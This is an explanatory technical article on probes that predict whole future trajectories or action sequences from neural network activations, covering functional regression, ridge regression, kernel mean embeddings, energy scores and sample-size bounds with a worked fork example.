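# Probing neural networks for whole trajectories and plans: what functional regression theory says

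## What is a probe whose output is a whole trajectory?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the internal numbers of a larger neural network, while the network stays fixed. Most probes predict a single label or number, such as whether a statement is true or where a robot is now. A trajectory probe predicts a whole function, such as the path an agent will follow over the next ten seconds. Statisticians have a mature theory of predicting functions, called functional regression. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have run a growing number of experiments that read future positions, moves or words out of a network. The theory and the experiments have mostly developed separately, so before applying a theorem about functional regression to a probe, someone has to match its terms to the probe's and check its assumptions.

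### Activations and ordinary probes

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers and produces a new list. A language model does this at every position in its text, where a position holds one token (a word or a piece of a word). The list at a given layer and position is the activation, a vector h of d numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with d = 2,880.

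Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to the vector it receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the activation at a given layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Some of those additions come from attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, so one vector can contain some information about much of the rest of the text.

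A linear probe on such a vector has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W is a table of weights and b a constant. For a numerical target g does nothing, and for a category it turns the raw outputs into probabilities. Researchers collect activations together with the right answers, choose W and b to make the prediction error small, and test the result on examples they kept back. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they found that classes become steadily easier to separate with a linear map as one goes deeper into a network.

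*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) is a reproduction study of a network that encodes frames of a simulated environment called TwoRoom. It fits a linear probe with a numerical target, the agent's current position, on 80% of 4,000 frames. On the remaining frames, the probe's predictions account for 99.77% of the variance in position (R² = 0.9977). Probes for monitoring tend to have even smaller outputs. The probes that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares all output one score per input.

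A good result shows that a map of the chosen form can decode the target from h, but not that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues stress this limit, which matters a great deal when the target is a future course of action. The result also depends on how the researcher describes the target. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the example of a network trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right 62 to 75% of the time when they classified the disc on a square as black or white, but reached 99% when they classified it as the current player's or the opponent's. From such cases they conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. For a trajectory probe, the definition of the feature also includes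 the quantity to follow, the time window and the sampling times.

### From a label to a function

Suppose an agent is walking down a corridor towards a fork. At time 0 a researcher stores an activation h from the network that steers the agent, then records the next ten seconds. Let y(t) be the agent's sideways position in metres after t seconds, with right as positive. The agent walks straight for four seconds, so y(t) is 0. Over the next two seconds it moves one metre to the left or right at a constant speed, and then it stays at that sideways position. If r(t) is the path for a right turn, the path for a left turn is −r(t). A rollout is one such recorded episode from a given starting point.

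The activation carries partial information about the choice. For simplicity, suppose all of this information is in the first of the d numbers, h₁, which lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0. The agent turns right with probability (1 + h₁)/2, so it always turns right at h₁ = 1, three times out of four at h₁ = 0.5, and half the time at h₁ = 0. A real network would probably spread the information over many of the d numbers, and a weighted sum of them would then replace h₁.

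To fit a probe to such data one needs a measure of how far a predicted path is from the true one. For two functions f and g on the interval from 0 to T, the usual choice starts from the inner product

⟨f, g⟩ = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) g(t) dt,

which does for functions what the dot product does for lists of numbers: multiply value by value, then add up. The length, or norm, of a function is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, and the distance between two functions is the length of their difference. All functions whose squared length is finite, taken together with this inner product, form a space that mathematicians call L². It is the standard example of a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles in which every sequence that settles down has a limit. No finite set of functions is enough to build all the others by adding and scaling, so L² has infinitely many dimensions. In the fork example ‖r‖² = 2/3 + 4, or about 4.67,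 where 2/3 comes from the drift and 4 from the last four seconds. The left and right paths lie 2‖r‖, about 4.3, apart.

The linear trajectory probe rests on the model

y = Bh + ε.

Here B maps the d entries of the activation h to a function, (Bh)(t) = h₁b₁(t) + … + h_d b_d(t), so B consists of d coefficient functions, one for each entry. *Interactive graphics for functional data analyses* (2016) gives the same formula with an added constant function, which drops out if one first subtracts the averages from h and y. The coefficient function b₁(t) is the change in the expected position at time t when h₁ increases by one and the other entries stay fixed. At the fork, b₁ is r and the other coefficient functions are zero.

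The remainder ε is the part of the trajectory that the activation does not predict. It is a function too, and it averages to zero over all cases with the same h. At h₁ = 0.5, it equals 0.5r(t) when the agent turns right and −1.5r(t) when it turns left, and these average to zero because right turns are three times as likely as left turns. The expected squared length of ε, E‖ε‖², is the total noise variance. Among cases with h₁ = 0.5, it is 0.75 × 4.67, or 3.5.

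### Squared error, the conditional mean and ridge regression

The standard way to choose B is to make the expected squared error E‖y − Bh‖² as small as possible, which means adding up the squared gap between prediction and truth over the whole interval. If one could choose any function of h, linear or otherwise, the best choice would be the conditional mean E[y | h], the average trajectory among all cases that share the same activation. Meunier, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Vector-Valued Spectral Regularization Learning Algorithms*, state this for outputs in a very general class of Hilbert spaces. The reason is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, which Mollenhauer, Mücke and Sullivan (2024), in *Learning linear operators*, write out:

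E‖y − Bh‖² = E‖E[y | h] − Bh‖² + E‖y − E[y | h]‖².

The last term doesn't depend on B, so training can only bring Bh closer to the conditional mean. At the fork, the conditional mean is h₁r(t). For h₁ = 0.5, that path ends half a metre to the right of centre, where no agent ever walks. The next section discusses this problem. Writing y = Bh + ε assumes that the conditional mean is linear in h. If it isn't, least squares still finds the linear map closest to the conditional mean.

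Two averages determine the solution. The covariance operator C = E[hhᵀ] is a d × d matrix that records how much activations vary in each direction: for a direction v of length one, vᵀCv is the variance along v. The cross-covariance C_yh = E[yhᵀ] pairs each entry of h with a function, the average of that entry times y(t). The error is smallest when

C_yh = BC,

and if C has an inverse, B = C_yh C⁻¹. In the fork example, with h₁ uncorrelated with the other entries, the first function in C_yh is the variance of h₁ times r(t). Division by the variance gives back r.

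With n recorded examples, researchers put sample averages Ĉ and Ĉ_yh in place of the true ones. Along directions in which activations hardly vary, the division then magnifies accidents of the sample. Ridge regression guards against this with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the map. It minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − Bhᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the coefficient functions. The answer is B̂ = Ĉ_yh(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with variance μ, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution by μ/(μ + λ). Take λ = 0.1 and three directions with variances 1, 0.1 and 0.001. The factors are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01: the probe keeps most of the first direction, half of the second and next to nothing of the third. Their sum, about 1.4, is the effective dimension, trace C(C + λ)⁻¹, the number of activation directions that the probe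 in effect fits.

Time enters the ridge formula only through Ĉ_yh, so the only recorded positions that affect the prediction for second 7 are those at second 7. A single trajectory probe therefore makes exactly the same predictions as separate ridge probes for each moment with the same λ. Many experimenters who fit a separate probe for each future step have thus been fitting trajectory probes. The equivalence no longer holds if the penalty also links neighbouring moments, for instance by penalising jagged curves.

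Neither Meunier and colleagues nor Mollenhauer and colleagues discuss neural network activations. To apply their theorems to a probe, we take h as the input and the trajectory as the output, and check some of their assumptions. Both papers require the trajectory to have a finite expected squared length, which is true for any agent in a bounded space. Meunier and colleagues also assume bounded features, which for a linear probe means activations of bounded length. Mollenhauer and colleagues assume independent examples, so ten activations from successive moments of one rollout do not qualify.

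### A finite input and an infinite output

Statisticians classify functional regression by whether the response, the predictors or both are functions. Morris (2014), in *Functional Regression*, distinguishes scalar-on-function, function-on-scalar and function-on-function regression, with the response named first. A trajectory probe is function-on-scalar regression, since it predicts a function from a list of numbers. Wu, Beaulac and Cao (2022), in *Neural Networks for Scalar Input and Functional Output*, give a typical example from outside AI. They predict how fertility varies with women's age in 92 countries, one curve per country, from 15 figures such as life expectancy and years of schooling. A probe has the same structure but thousands of inputs.

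Much of the classical theory, however, deals with functions as inputs, which cause its best-known difficulty. Solving C_yh = BC for B requires inverting C. When the input is a curve, C acts on an infinite-dimensional space, and the variances along its directions typically form an infinite sequence that tends to zero. Inverting C means dividing by these variances, so a tiny error in C_yh can become an arbitrarily large error in B. *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (Wang, Chiou and Müller, 2015) describes function-on-function regression as ill-posed for this reason, and a best bounded linear map need not even exist.

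None of this arises from the output. An activation has d entries, so the smallest variance that is not zero is some fixed positive number, and division by it has a limit. Mollenhauer and colleagues remark that a best linear map always exists when the input is finite-dimensional, and their remark covers outputs of infinite dimension too. (Whether the number of outputs affects how many examples a probe needs is a separate matter, for a later section.)

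Existence is a modest guarantee because it concerns the true averages, and samples can be small. Arghal and colleagues train on 3,000 trajectories and read three activations of 2,880 numbers for each. A linear probe on all three concatenated would have 8,640 inputs, but the sample covariance of 3,000 examples spans at most 3,000 directions. Infinitely many maps would achieve the same lowest training error, and a penalty such as ridge regression's selects one of them.

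### Why the grid should not matter

Morris describes the ideal observations in functional data analysis as functions and the actual data as samples on a discrete grid. *VITAL* (2026), a study of driving planners, stores each trajectory as 40 points at ten per second, each with two coordinates and a heading. Four seconds of driving therefore become 120 numbers, which one could treat as a vector.

This works for a single grid. But if someone records the same drives at a hundred points per second, any guarantee that worsens with the number of outputs becomes weaker, even though the car and the network haven't changed. In the fork example, the squared values of r add up to 5.25 when sampled once a second and to 47.2 when sampled ten times a second, although the path is the same. If each squared value is multiplied by the time between samples, the totals are 5.25 and 4.72, and finer grids bring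 them ever closer to ‖r‖², about 4.67. The choice between the two sums doesn't affect the ridge probe fitted at any given moment, but it changes the meaning of the probe's total error and of any theorem that bounds it. A bound in the L² norm holds for the function itself, so it does not worsen as the grid becomes finer.

Researchers who train networks to map functions to functions have a related requirement. *Neural Operator* (2021) calls an architecture discretization-invariant if, roughly, its outputs approach those of one fixed map between functions as the grid becomes finer. The paper also checks in experiments that the error stays about constant as the resolution changes. One trained model can then handle data recorded at different resolutions.

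A poor grid still causes error. *Operator Learning* (2025) counts the error from training a model on a grid of limited size and evaluating it at full resolution as a separate kind of error. If someone recorded the agent at the fork only at seconds 0, 2 and 4, the data would not show it turning, and no theorem about L² could recover the missing turn.

### Targets met in practice

The most literal kind of trajectory is a series of positions over time. *W2A* (2026) applies a linear probe to the part of a robot's network that produces its actions, and predicts the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image now, five steps later and ten steps later. The probe's output is therefore a function of time on a grid of three points.

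Action sequences consist of moves such as "left", which must first be converted to numbers. Arghal and colleagues decode the next ten moves of GPT-OSS-20B as it steers through a maze-like grid. Each move is one of four directions, so the sequence can be written as a table of ten rows and four columns, with a 1 in each row for the chosen direction and zeros elsewhere. Tables of this size form a Hilbert space of 40 dimensions, and the conditional mean gives the probability of each direction at each step. Arghal and colleagues' decoder, however, is a small transformer that outputs all ten moves at once, so that it cannot base later moves on its own earlier guesses. Theorems about ridge regression do not cover it because it is not a linear map.

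The target can also be the network's own future activations. Then y(k) is the activation k steps from now, a vector of d numbers, and the inner product sums over the entries of these vectors as well as over the steps.

Finally, y(k) can be an outcome k steps after the activation, where k is called the look-ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trains a separate linear probe for each of several look-aheads to predict which token a language model will produce k positions later. It minimizes cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, instead of the squared error used in ridge regression. For a yes-or-no event, such as the agent's first step into the right-hand corridor, y(k) is 1 if the event happens exactly k steps ahead and 0 otherwise, so its conditional mean is the probability that the event happens at that step.

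## Which function does the training recover?

Squared-error training pulls a trajectory probe towards the conditional mean, which can be a path that no agent takes when the possible futures divide.

### The path down the middle

Agents at the fork with h₁ = 0 turn left and right equally often, so their average path is ½r(t) − ½r(t) = 0. This is a straight walk down the middle, where none of them goes after the fourth second. The squared error of this prediction is ‖r‖², about 4.67, whichever way the agent turns. A probe that always predicts the right turn has no error half the time and a squared error of ‖2r‖², about 18.67, the other half, which averages to 9.33. Predicting a path the agents actually take therefore doubles the average squared error. More data won't change that, because the middle path has the lowest average squared error for the true distribution, not just for a small sample.

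An accurate probe can therefore report a path that no agent plans to take. It also gives the same output for an agent that always walks straight on. An overseer's alarm that sounds whenever the predicted path enters the left-hand corridor would stay silent at h₁ = 0, even though half of these agents go there.

If the overseer knows that there are only two branches, they can still calculate the probability of a right turn from the mean. For a predicted end point of h₁ metres, it is (1 + h₁)/2. If there is a third branch, straight ahead, the mean no longer determines the probabilities. An average end point of 0 is then consistent with any probability of going straight, from 0 to 1.

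Minimizing the expected distance instead of the expected squared distance changes the best single prediction but does not improve it. At h₁ = 0.5 the best prediction is the full right turn, which is a real path but does not show that one agent in four turns left. When left and right turns are equally likely, every path cr(t) with −1 ≤ c ≤ 1 does equally well, including the full left and right turns.

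### How the norm decides what counts as error

The inner product in the last section weights every moment equally. One can instead multiply the squared gap between two paths at time t by a weight w(t) before integrating. If w(t) falls with t, the norm discounts the far future. If w(t) is one over the variance of y(t), each squared gap is scaled relative to how much paths vary at that time. One can also compare velocities by integrating the squared gap between the paths' derivatives.

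These choices can reverse the ranking of two probes. Suppose an agent is certain to turn right, so the true path is r(t). One probe predicts the full turn one second late, r(t − 1). The other has the right timing but underestimates the size of the turn, predicting 0.6r(t). Their squared errors are below and are comparable only within a row.

| Error measure | Late turn | Short turn |
|---|---|---|
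| Equal weight on all times | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Weight that halves every second | 0.0099 | 0.0058 |
| Each moment divided by its variance | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Velocity only | 0.50 | 0.08 |

With equal weights, the late turn has the lower error, because its error is over by second 7 while the short turn stays 0.4 metres off to the end. Discounting favours the short turn, whose error is smaller while the agent is turning. Rescaling by variance also favours the short turn, but it needs care when the variance is close to zero. The variance across all agents at the fork is r(t)², which is zero for the first four seconds, so the calculation in the table leaves those seconds out. Just after second 4 the variance is tiny, so an error of centimetres counts as much as an error of a metre does later. The velocity measure ignores constant offsets, so a prediction 0.3 metres too far right throughout would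 get a perfect score.

The right measure depends on the use. Someone who wants to know where the agent ends up should prefer the late turn, but someone who has to react as the turn begins may prefer the other. Statisticians have met the same problem. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) cites several studies that recommend a distance other than L² for tests on curves.

No choice of this kind removes the averaging, though. In *Regularised Least-Squares Regression with Infinite-Dimensional Output Space*, Park and Muandet (2020) prove the Pythagorean split of the last section for any separable Hilbert space (one that a countable set of functions can approximate). The conditional mean is therefore the best prediction under every weighting that gives each moment a positive weight. A linear probe without a penalty even learns the same map under all these weightings, because the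 formula B = C_yh C⁻¹ contains no inner product between trajectories.

The norm does affect training when something, such as a ridge penalty, keeps the probe from minimizing the error at every time. If the weights w(t) apply to the error but not to the ridge penalty, the probe for time t has an effective penalty of λ/w(t). With a weight that halves every second, the penalty is 1,024 times as strong at second 10 as at second 0, so long-range predictions shrink more.

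### Regressing features of the future

Changing the target while keeping squared error avoids this problem. A yes-or-no target would give the overseer at the fork the probability of a left turn, but no other probability. The kernel mean embedding extends this idea to infinitely many targets at once, and represents a whole probability distribution as one point in a Hilbert space.

Write z for a future, which may be a path or a sequence of actions. The construction starts from a kernel, a symmetric function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two futures are. It must also be positive definite, which means that Σ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) is never negative, whatever the futures and the numbers aᵢ. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

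k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²),

which is 1 for identical futures and falls towards 0 over a distance of a few σ. Every kernel comes with a Hilbert space of functions of the future. In that space each future z has a feature ψ(z) = k(·, z), with the property that

f(z) = ⟨f, ψ(z)⟩

for every f in the space. To evaluate f at z, one takes an inner product.

The conditional mean embedding is the average feature, μ(h) = E[ψ(z) | h]. Because inner products are linear, averaging both sides of the last formula gives

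E[f(z) | h] = ⟨f, μ(h)⟩,

so the single object μ(h) contains the expectation of every function in the kernel's space. Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, define the embedding in this way. They also prove that it is the unique minimizer of the expected squared error E‖ψ(z) − F(h)‖² over all functions F with finite expected squared length. Regressing ψ(z) on h therefore recovers it, a link that *Conditional mean embeddings as regressors* (2012) had already made. It is the same theorem as before, applied to a richer output. Meunier and colleagues list the embedding among the problems that their results on infinite-dimensional outputs cover, so the theory of how many examples a probe needs carries over as well.

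With n recorded pairs (hᵢ, zᵢ), ridge regression gives the estimate

μ̂(h) = Σ βᵢ(h) ψ(zᵢ), where β(h) = (K + nλI)⁻¹k_h.

Here K is the n × n table of similarities between training activations, and k_h lists the similarities between the new activation and each of them. For a linear probe with a constant term, the similarity of h and h′ is 1 + hᵀh′. The estimated expectation of f is then Σ βᵢ(h) f(zᵢ), a weighted sum over the training futures. Computing it doesn't require writing out the infinitely long features. The weights don't depend on f, so the same fit can be used to estimate the expectation of every function f of the future.

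### Recovering the two branches

Suppose eight training rollouts start from the fork. Four start at h₁ = 0.5, of which three turn right and one turns left. The other four start at h₁ = −0.5, of which one turns right and three turn left. A linear probe with a constant term, fitted on h₁ alone without a penalty, gives a rollout that started at aᵢ the weight (1 + 4h₁aᵢ)/8.

At h₁ = 0 every weight is 1/8, so the four right turns and the four left turns each total ½, which matches the true probabilities. At h₁ = 0.5 the weights are ¼ for rollouts from 0.5 and zero for the others, which gives 0.75 for a right turn. At h₁ = 1 the weights are 3/8 and −1/8 respectively, and those on the right turns add up to exactly 1. A review, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), warns that the weights need not be positive or sum to one, so one can't treat them individually as probabilities.

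Taking f = ψ(g) for a candidate path g shows the branches in the embedding itself. The result is the expected similarity between g and the agent's future. At h₁ = 0, with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, this is 0.50 for the right path, 0.50 for the left path and 0.10 for the path down the middle. For an agent that always walks straight, these values are 0.10, 0.10 and 1, although the conditional mean is the same in both cases.

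In a real application, the branches are not known beforehand, so one has to search for them. The review describes two methods. The first fits a mixture of Gaussians whose embedding is as close as possible to μ̂(h). Fitting the mixture's weights is easy, but fitting the positions of its centres generally is not. The second, kernel herding, picks futures one at a time so that the average feature of the picks stays close to the embedding. At the fork with even odds, it would first pick one branch, say the right. Picking the right branch again would leave the average unchanged, so it would pick the left next, and the average of the two picks would match the embedding.

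### When the embedding determines the distribution

Some kernels lose information. With k(z, z′) = ⟨z, z′⟩, the feature of a path is the path itself, so the embedding is only the conditional mean. A kernel is characteristic if no two distributions share an embedding. Park and Muandet note that the Gaussian kernel has this property for lists of numbers. *Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures* (Ziegel, Ginsbourger and Dümbgen, 2022) proves that it also has the property on any separable Hilbert space, including L², so the result covers trajectories. The proof shows that two distributions with the same embedding agree on every projection to finitely many dimensions and must therefore be equal.

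The choice of norm also matters, because the kernel contains a distance. Ziegel and colleagues point out that the Gaussian formula no longer gives a valid kernel when the distance between two continuous paths is the largest gap between them.

A characteristic kernel guarantees that different distributions have different embeddings, but the difference can be very small. With σ = 1, the squared distance between the embeddings of the even-odds agent and the agent that always walks straight is 1.31. With σ = 20 it is 0.0001, and the even-odds embedding is higher on the middle path (0.994) than on either branch (0.988). That embedding still determines the distribution in theory, but sampling error would easily hide such a small difference. For this reason, σ should not be much larger than the distance between the branches one wants to separate.

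The form of the regression on the activation also limits what training can recover. At the fork, a linear probe is exactly right because the probability of each branch is linear in h₁. If the true probability followed an S-shaped curve, the probe's straight line could rise above 1. Park and Muandet prove that the estimate approaches the true embedding for every joint distribution. Their proof requires bounded kernels, a penalty that shrinks slowly enough, and a regression flexible enough to approximate any map from h. A Gaussian kernel on the activations meets the last condition, but a linear probe does not.

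### Sequences of actions

The recipe needs only a kernel, not a path in metres, so it also works for discrete actions. The simplest kernel is 1 when two sequences are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the embedding is a table of the probability of every possible sequence. But ten moves in four directions allow 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, and no training set will contain most of them. The kernel also treats two sequences that differ in one move as unrelated.

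Counting the matching moves has the opposite problem. Its features amount to the ten-by-four table from the last section, so the embedding holds only the probability of each move at each step. An agent that moves left-left or right-right with equal probability then looks the same as one that moves left-right or right-left with equal probability.

A kernel that multiplies together a factor of 1 for each move that matches and ½ for each that doesn't avoids both problems. This kernel is characteristic on sequences of a fixed length. At the left-left sequence, the embedding has the value 0.625 under the first agent and 0.5 under the second.

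When two trajectories are compared step by step, one extra pause at the start shifts every later move and makes the same route look different. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes alignment kernels, which add up the similarity over all ways of lining up two sequences and can compare sequences of different lengths. The local alignment kernel includes an explicit term for gaps. The paper is about proteins, but an agent's one-step pause is similar to a gap in a protein sequence.

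### Gaussian and flow-based forecasts

A probe can output a distribution to sample from, instead of an embedding. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trains two such models. Both take a language model's activations on a prompt and predict the average activation over its answer, which varies between sampled answers.

Their Gaussian model centres a bell-shaped distribution on a neural network's prediction. The distribution spreads in the same directions for every prompt, but its overall width can vary. At the fork with h₁ = 0, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance would still have the wrong shape. It would produce the paths ur(t), where u is a standard normal number. About 38% of these paths end within half a metre of the centre, where no agent ends up, and the middle path is the most likely.

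The flow model can represent separate branches. It starts from random noise ε and moves it step by step until it is a sample of the future. Each training example uses a recorded future y, a random draw of ε, and a point on the straight line between them, (1 − s)ε + sy, with s between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity y − ε from that point, s and the activations. Training again minimizes squared error, so the network recovers a conditional mean, in this case the mean velocity given those inputs. Most lines through a point right of centre lead to the right-hand branch, so the average velocity carries the sample there. Noise that starts left of centre moves to the left-hand branch, and few samples end up in between.

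A flow needs a much larger model (353 million parameters in He and Jiralerspong's case) and 32 network evaluations for each batch of samples. It is worth using only if the futures branch or have some other shape that a Gaussian can't represent. On He and Jiralerspong's main test set, the Gaussian scored slightly better.

### The energy score

To compare such forecasts one needs an error measure for distributions, even though each rollout shows only one outcome. The energy score of a forecast P, when the outcome is y, is

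E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent samples from P, and lower is better. As *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains, the first term measures the distance to the outcome, and alone it would favour a forecast collapsed to a single point. The other term gives credit for admitted uncertainty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state that for lists of numbers the energy score is strictly proper: on average the true distribution has a lower score than any other forecast. Ziegel and colleagues give the property of L² that extends this to whole functions. The distances must not be squared. With squares, the formula reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, and the branches disappear again.

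At the fork with h₁ = 0, the average scores are:

| Forecast | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| Middle path only | 2.16 |
| Right path only | 2.16 |
| Gaussian with the correct mean and variance | 1.30 |
| Left or right at even odds | 1.08 |

The true distribution scores best, as it must. Most of the improvement over a single path comes from having the right amount of spread, and separating the branches adds only the last 0.22. With noisy data, a Gaussian and a flow can therefore have nearly equal energy scores even though only the flow shows that there is a choice between two paths, so samples are worth plotting as well.

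Waghmare and Ziegel also give an unbiased estimate of the score from a finite number of samples, so a forecast can be scored without a formula for its density. He and Jiralerspong use 64 samples per forecast. The score is also closely related to the kernel mean embedding. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) derives it from the kernel ‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖. On average, a forecast scores worse than the true distribution by half the squared distance between their embeddings under that kernel.

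A strictly proper score guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, so choosing a score raises the same problem as choosing a norm. *Proper Scoring Rules, Gradients, Divergences, and Entropies for Paths and Time Series* (2021) constructs scores specifically for paths, including a version that treats two paths as the same if they differ only in their timing. Under that version, the probe that predicted the turn a second late would have made no error.

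## How many examples does such a probe need?

A probe that predicts a whole trajectory needs roughly as many examples as one that predicts a single number. This holds as long as the total noise variance is finite and the trajectory depends no more heavily than the number does on directions in which activations hardly vary. This follows from how ridge regression combines its training examples.

### One set of weights for every output

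Like the embedding estimate in the last section, the prediction of a ridge probe is a weighted sum over the training examples, here of whole trajectories:

B̂h = Σ βᵢ(h) yᵢ, where β(h) = (K + nλI)⁻¹k_h.

*Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (Li, Meunier and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for outputs in any separable Hilbert space. The weights are the same as in the last section, with hᵀh′ as the similarity of two activations h and h′, so they do not depend on the trajectories.

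A researcher may want only one number from each trajectory, such as the agent's average sideways position over the last four seconds. Any such linear summary has the form ⟨g, y⟩ for some function g (here g is ¼ from second 6 to second 10 and 0 before). A scalar ridge probe trained on the numbers ⟨g, yᵢ⟩ with the same λ predicts Σ βᵢ(h)⟨g, yᵢ⟩, which equals ⟨g, B̂h⟩. Training on the number therefore gives the same prediction as computing it from the predicted trajectory. This equivalence, described in the first section for the position at a single moment, also holds for averages, differences between two times or the strength of an oscillation, but it fails if the researcher tunes λ separately for each summary.

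The errors add up in a similarly simple way. Take functions e₁, e₂, … of length one, at right angles to each other, from which one can build every trajectory. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖B̂h − Bh‖² = Σⱼ (⟨eⱼ, B̂h⟩ − ⟨eⱼ, Bh⟩)².

The squared error of the trajectory probe is thus the sum of the squared errors of infinitely many scalar probes. This sum is finite if the total noise variance, E‖ε‖², is finite, because the part of each scalar error that comes from noise is proportional to the noise variance in that one summary, and these variances add up to E‖ε‖².

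### Bias and variance

To turn this into a bound, suppose that y = Bh + ε with independent examples, and write V for the total noise variance, or for its largest value if it changes with the activation. At the fork it is largest at h₁ = 0, where V = 4.67. Putting yᵢ = Bhᵢ + εᵢ into the ridge formula gives

B̂ − B = −λB(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ + (1/n) Σ εᵢhᵢᵀ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹.

The term with λB is the bias, the error that the penalty would cause even if the data had no noise. The sum over the εᵢ averages to zero, and its expected squared size is the variance.

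For the bias, it helps to choose axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let μᵢ be the variance along axis i, with the largest first, and bᵢ the coefficient function that belongs to it. Axis i then contributes μᵢ‖bᵢ‖² to the average squared length of the predictable part of the trajectory. If the sample covariance Ĉ is close to the true C, ridge regression loses a share (λ/(μᵢ + λ))² of that contribution, so the squared bias is about

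Σ μᵢ‖bᵢ‖² (λ/(μᵢ + λ))².

For the variance, consider the noise term at a new activation h. The noise in one example is uncorrelated with the noise in another, so all the cross terms average to zero. This leaves

(1/n²) Σ E‖εᵢ‖² (hᵢᵀ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹h)².

The trajectories enter this expression only through E‖εᵢ‖², which is at most V. Everything else concerns activations. Averaging over h replaces hhᵀ by C, and the variance is then at most

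(V/n) trace[Ĉ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹C(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹] ≤ (V/n) trace[C(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹].

The inequality holds because Ĉ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ never stretches a vector. If Ĉ equals C, the last trace is the effective dimension, or d(λ) in formulas. So

variance ≤ V d(λ)/n.

There is no separate term for the number of outputs.

In reality Ĉ differs from C, and the probe has to work on activations outside the training set. Mourtada and Rosasco (2022), in *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design*, show that this costs at most a factor of 1 + R²/(λn) in the variance, where R is the greatest length an activation can have. Their full bound is

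expected excess error ≤ (1 + R²/(λn))² λ‖B‖² + (1 + R²/(λn)) V d(λ)/n,

where the excess error is the average squared distance between the prediction and the conditional mean. They prove it for a single output number. It carries over to trajectories because, as the calculation above shows, V simply takes the place of the scalar noise variance.

The variance bound is also slightly loose. Ridge regression multiplies the noise along axis i by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), so it multiplies the noise variance by the square of that factor. The bound for fixed activations in *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) uses the sum of these squares, which is never larger than the effective dimension. According to the same paper, a conditional mean that is not linear in h does not affect the expected excess error when the activations are fixed, but adds to it when they are a random sample, as they are for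 a probe.

### A worked case

Take an activation with d = 4,096 entries whose variances along its uncorrelated axes are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, falling as i⁻². With λ = 10⁻⁴, the factor μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) is 1/(1 + (i/100)²). It is 0.92 for the 30th axis, 0.5 for the 100th and 0.01 for the 1,000th. Added up over all 4,096 axes, the factors give an effective dimension of about 154. Other penalties give:

| λ | Effective dimension |
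|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 15 |
| 10⁻³ | 49 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 154 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 472 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,331 |
| 0 | 4,096 |

With 100,000 examples, the fork's noise (V = 4.67) and λ = 10⁻⁴, d(λ) is 154 and V d(λ)/n is 0.0072. If every activation has the average squared length, 1.64, Mourtada and Rosasco's correction factor of 1.16 raises this to 0.0084. The actual variance is nearer half of 0.0072, because the squared shrinkage factors sum to about 78 instead of 154. For a probe without a penalty, 4,096 replaces 154 and the result is 0.19. In the L² norm, none of these figures depends on the sampling rate.

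The bias depends on which axes carry the information about the turn. If it is all on the 10th axis, the probe loses one ten-thousandth of the predictable part of the path, measured in squared length. On the 100th axis it loses a quarter. On the 1,000th it loses 98%, and the predicted turns are about 1% of the right size, so the network will seem to hold no information about the turn. Lowering λ to 10⁻⁶ would bring those predicted turns up to half their proper size, but it would also raise the effective dimension to 1,331, so keeping V d(λ)/n the same would require almost nine times as many examples. A small variance therefore does not show that a probe would have found a signal in a low-variance direction.

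### How fast the error falls

With more data, the probe can use a smaller λ, which lowers the bias. How quickly the total error falls depends on the spectral decay p and the smoothness β.

The spectral decay is a property of the activations. If μᵢ falls as i^(−1/p), the effective dimension grows as λ^(−p). The worked case has p = 1/2, so each hundredfold cut in λ at first multiplies the effective dimension by about ten. A smaller p means fewer directions hold most of the variance.

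The smoothness describes the map from activations to trajectories. It is β if the sum

Σ ‖bᵢ‖² μᵢ^(1−β)

is finite. At β = 1 this is the ordinary squared size ‖B‖². At β = 2 each ‖bᵢ‖² is divided by μᵢ, so the coefficient functions have to shrink quickly along the low-variance axes. This kind of smoothness has nothing to do with whether the path itself is jagged. For β up to 2, each term of the bias satisfies λ²μᵢ^β/(μᵢ + λ)² ≤ λ^β, so the squared bias is at most a constant times λ^β.

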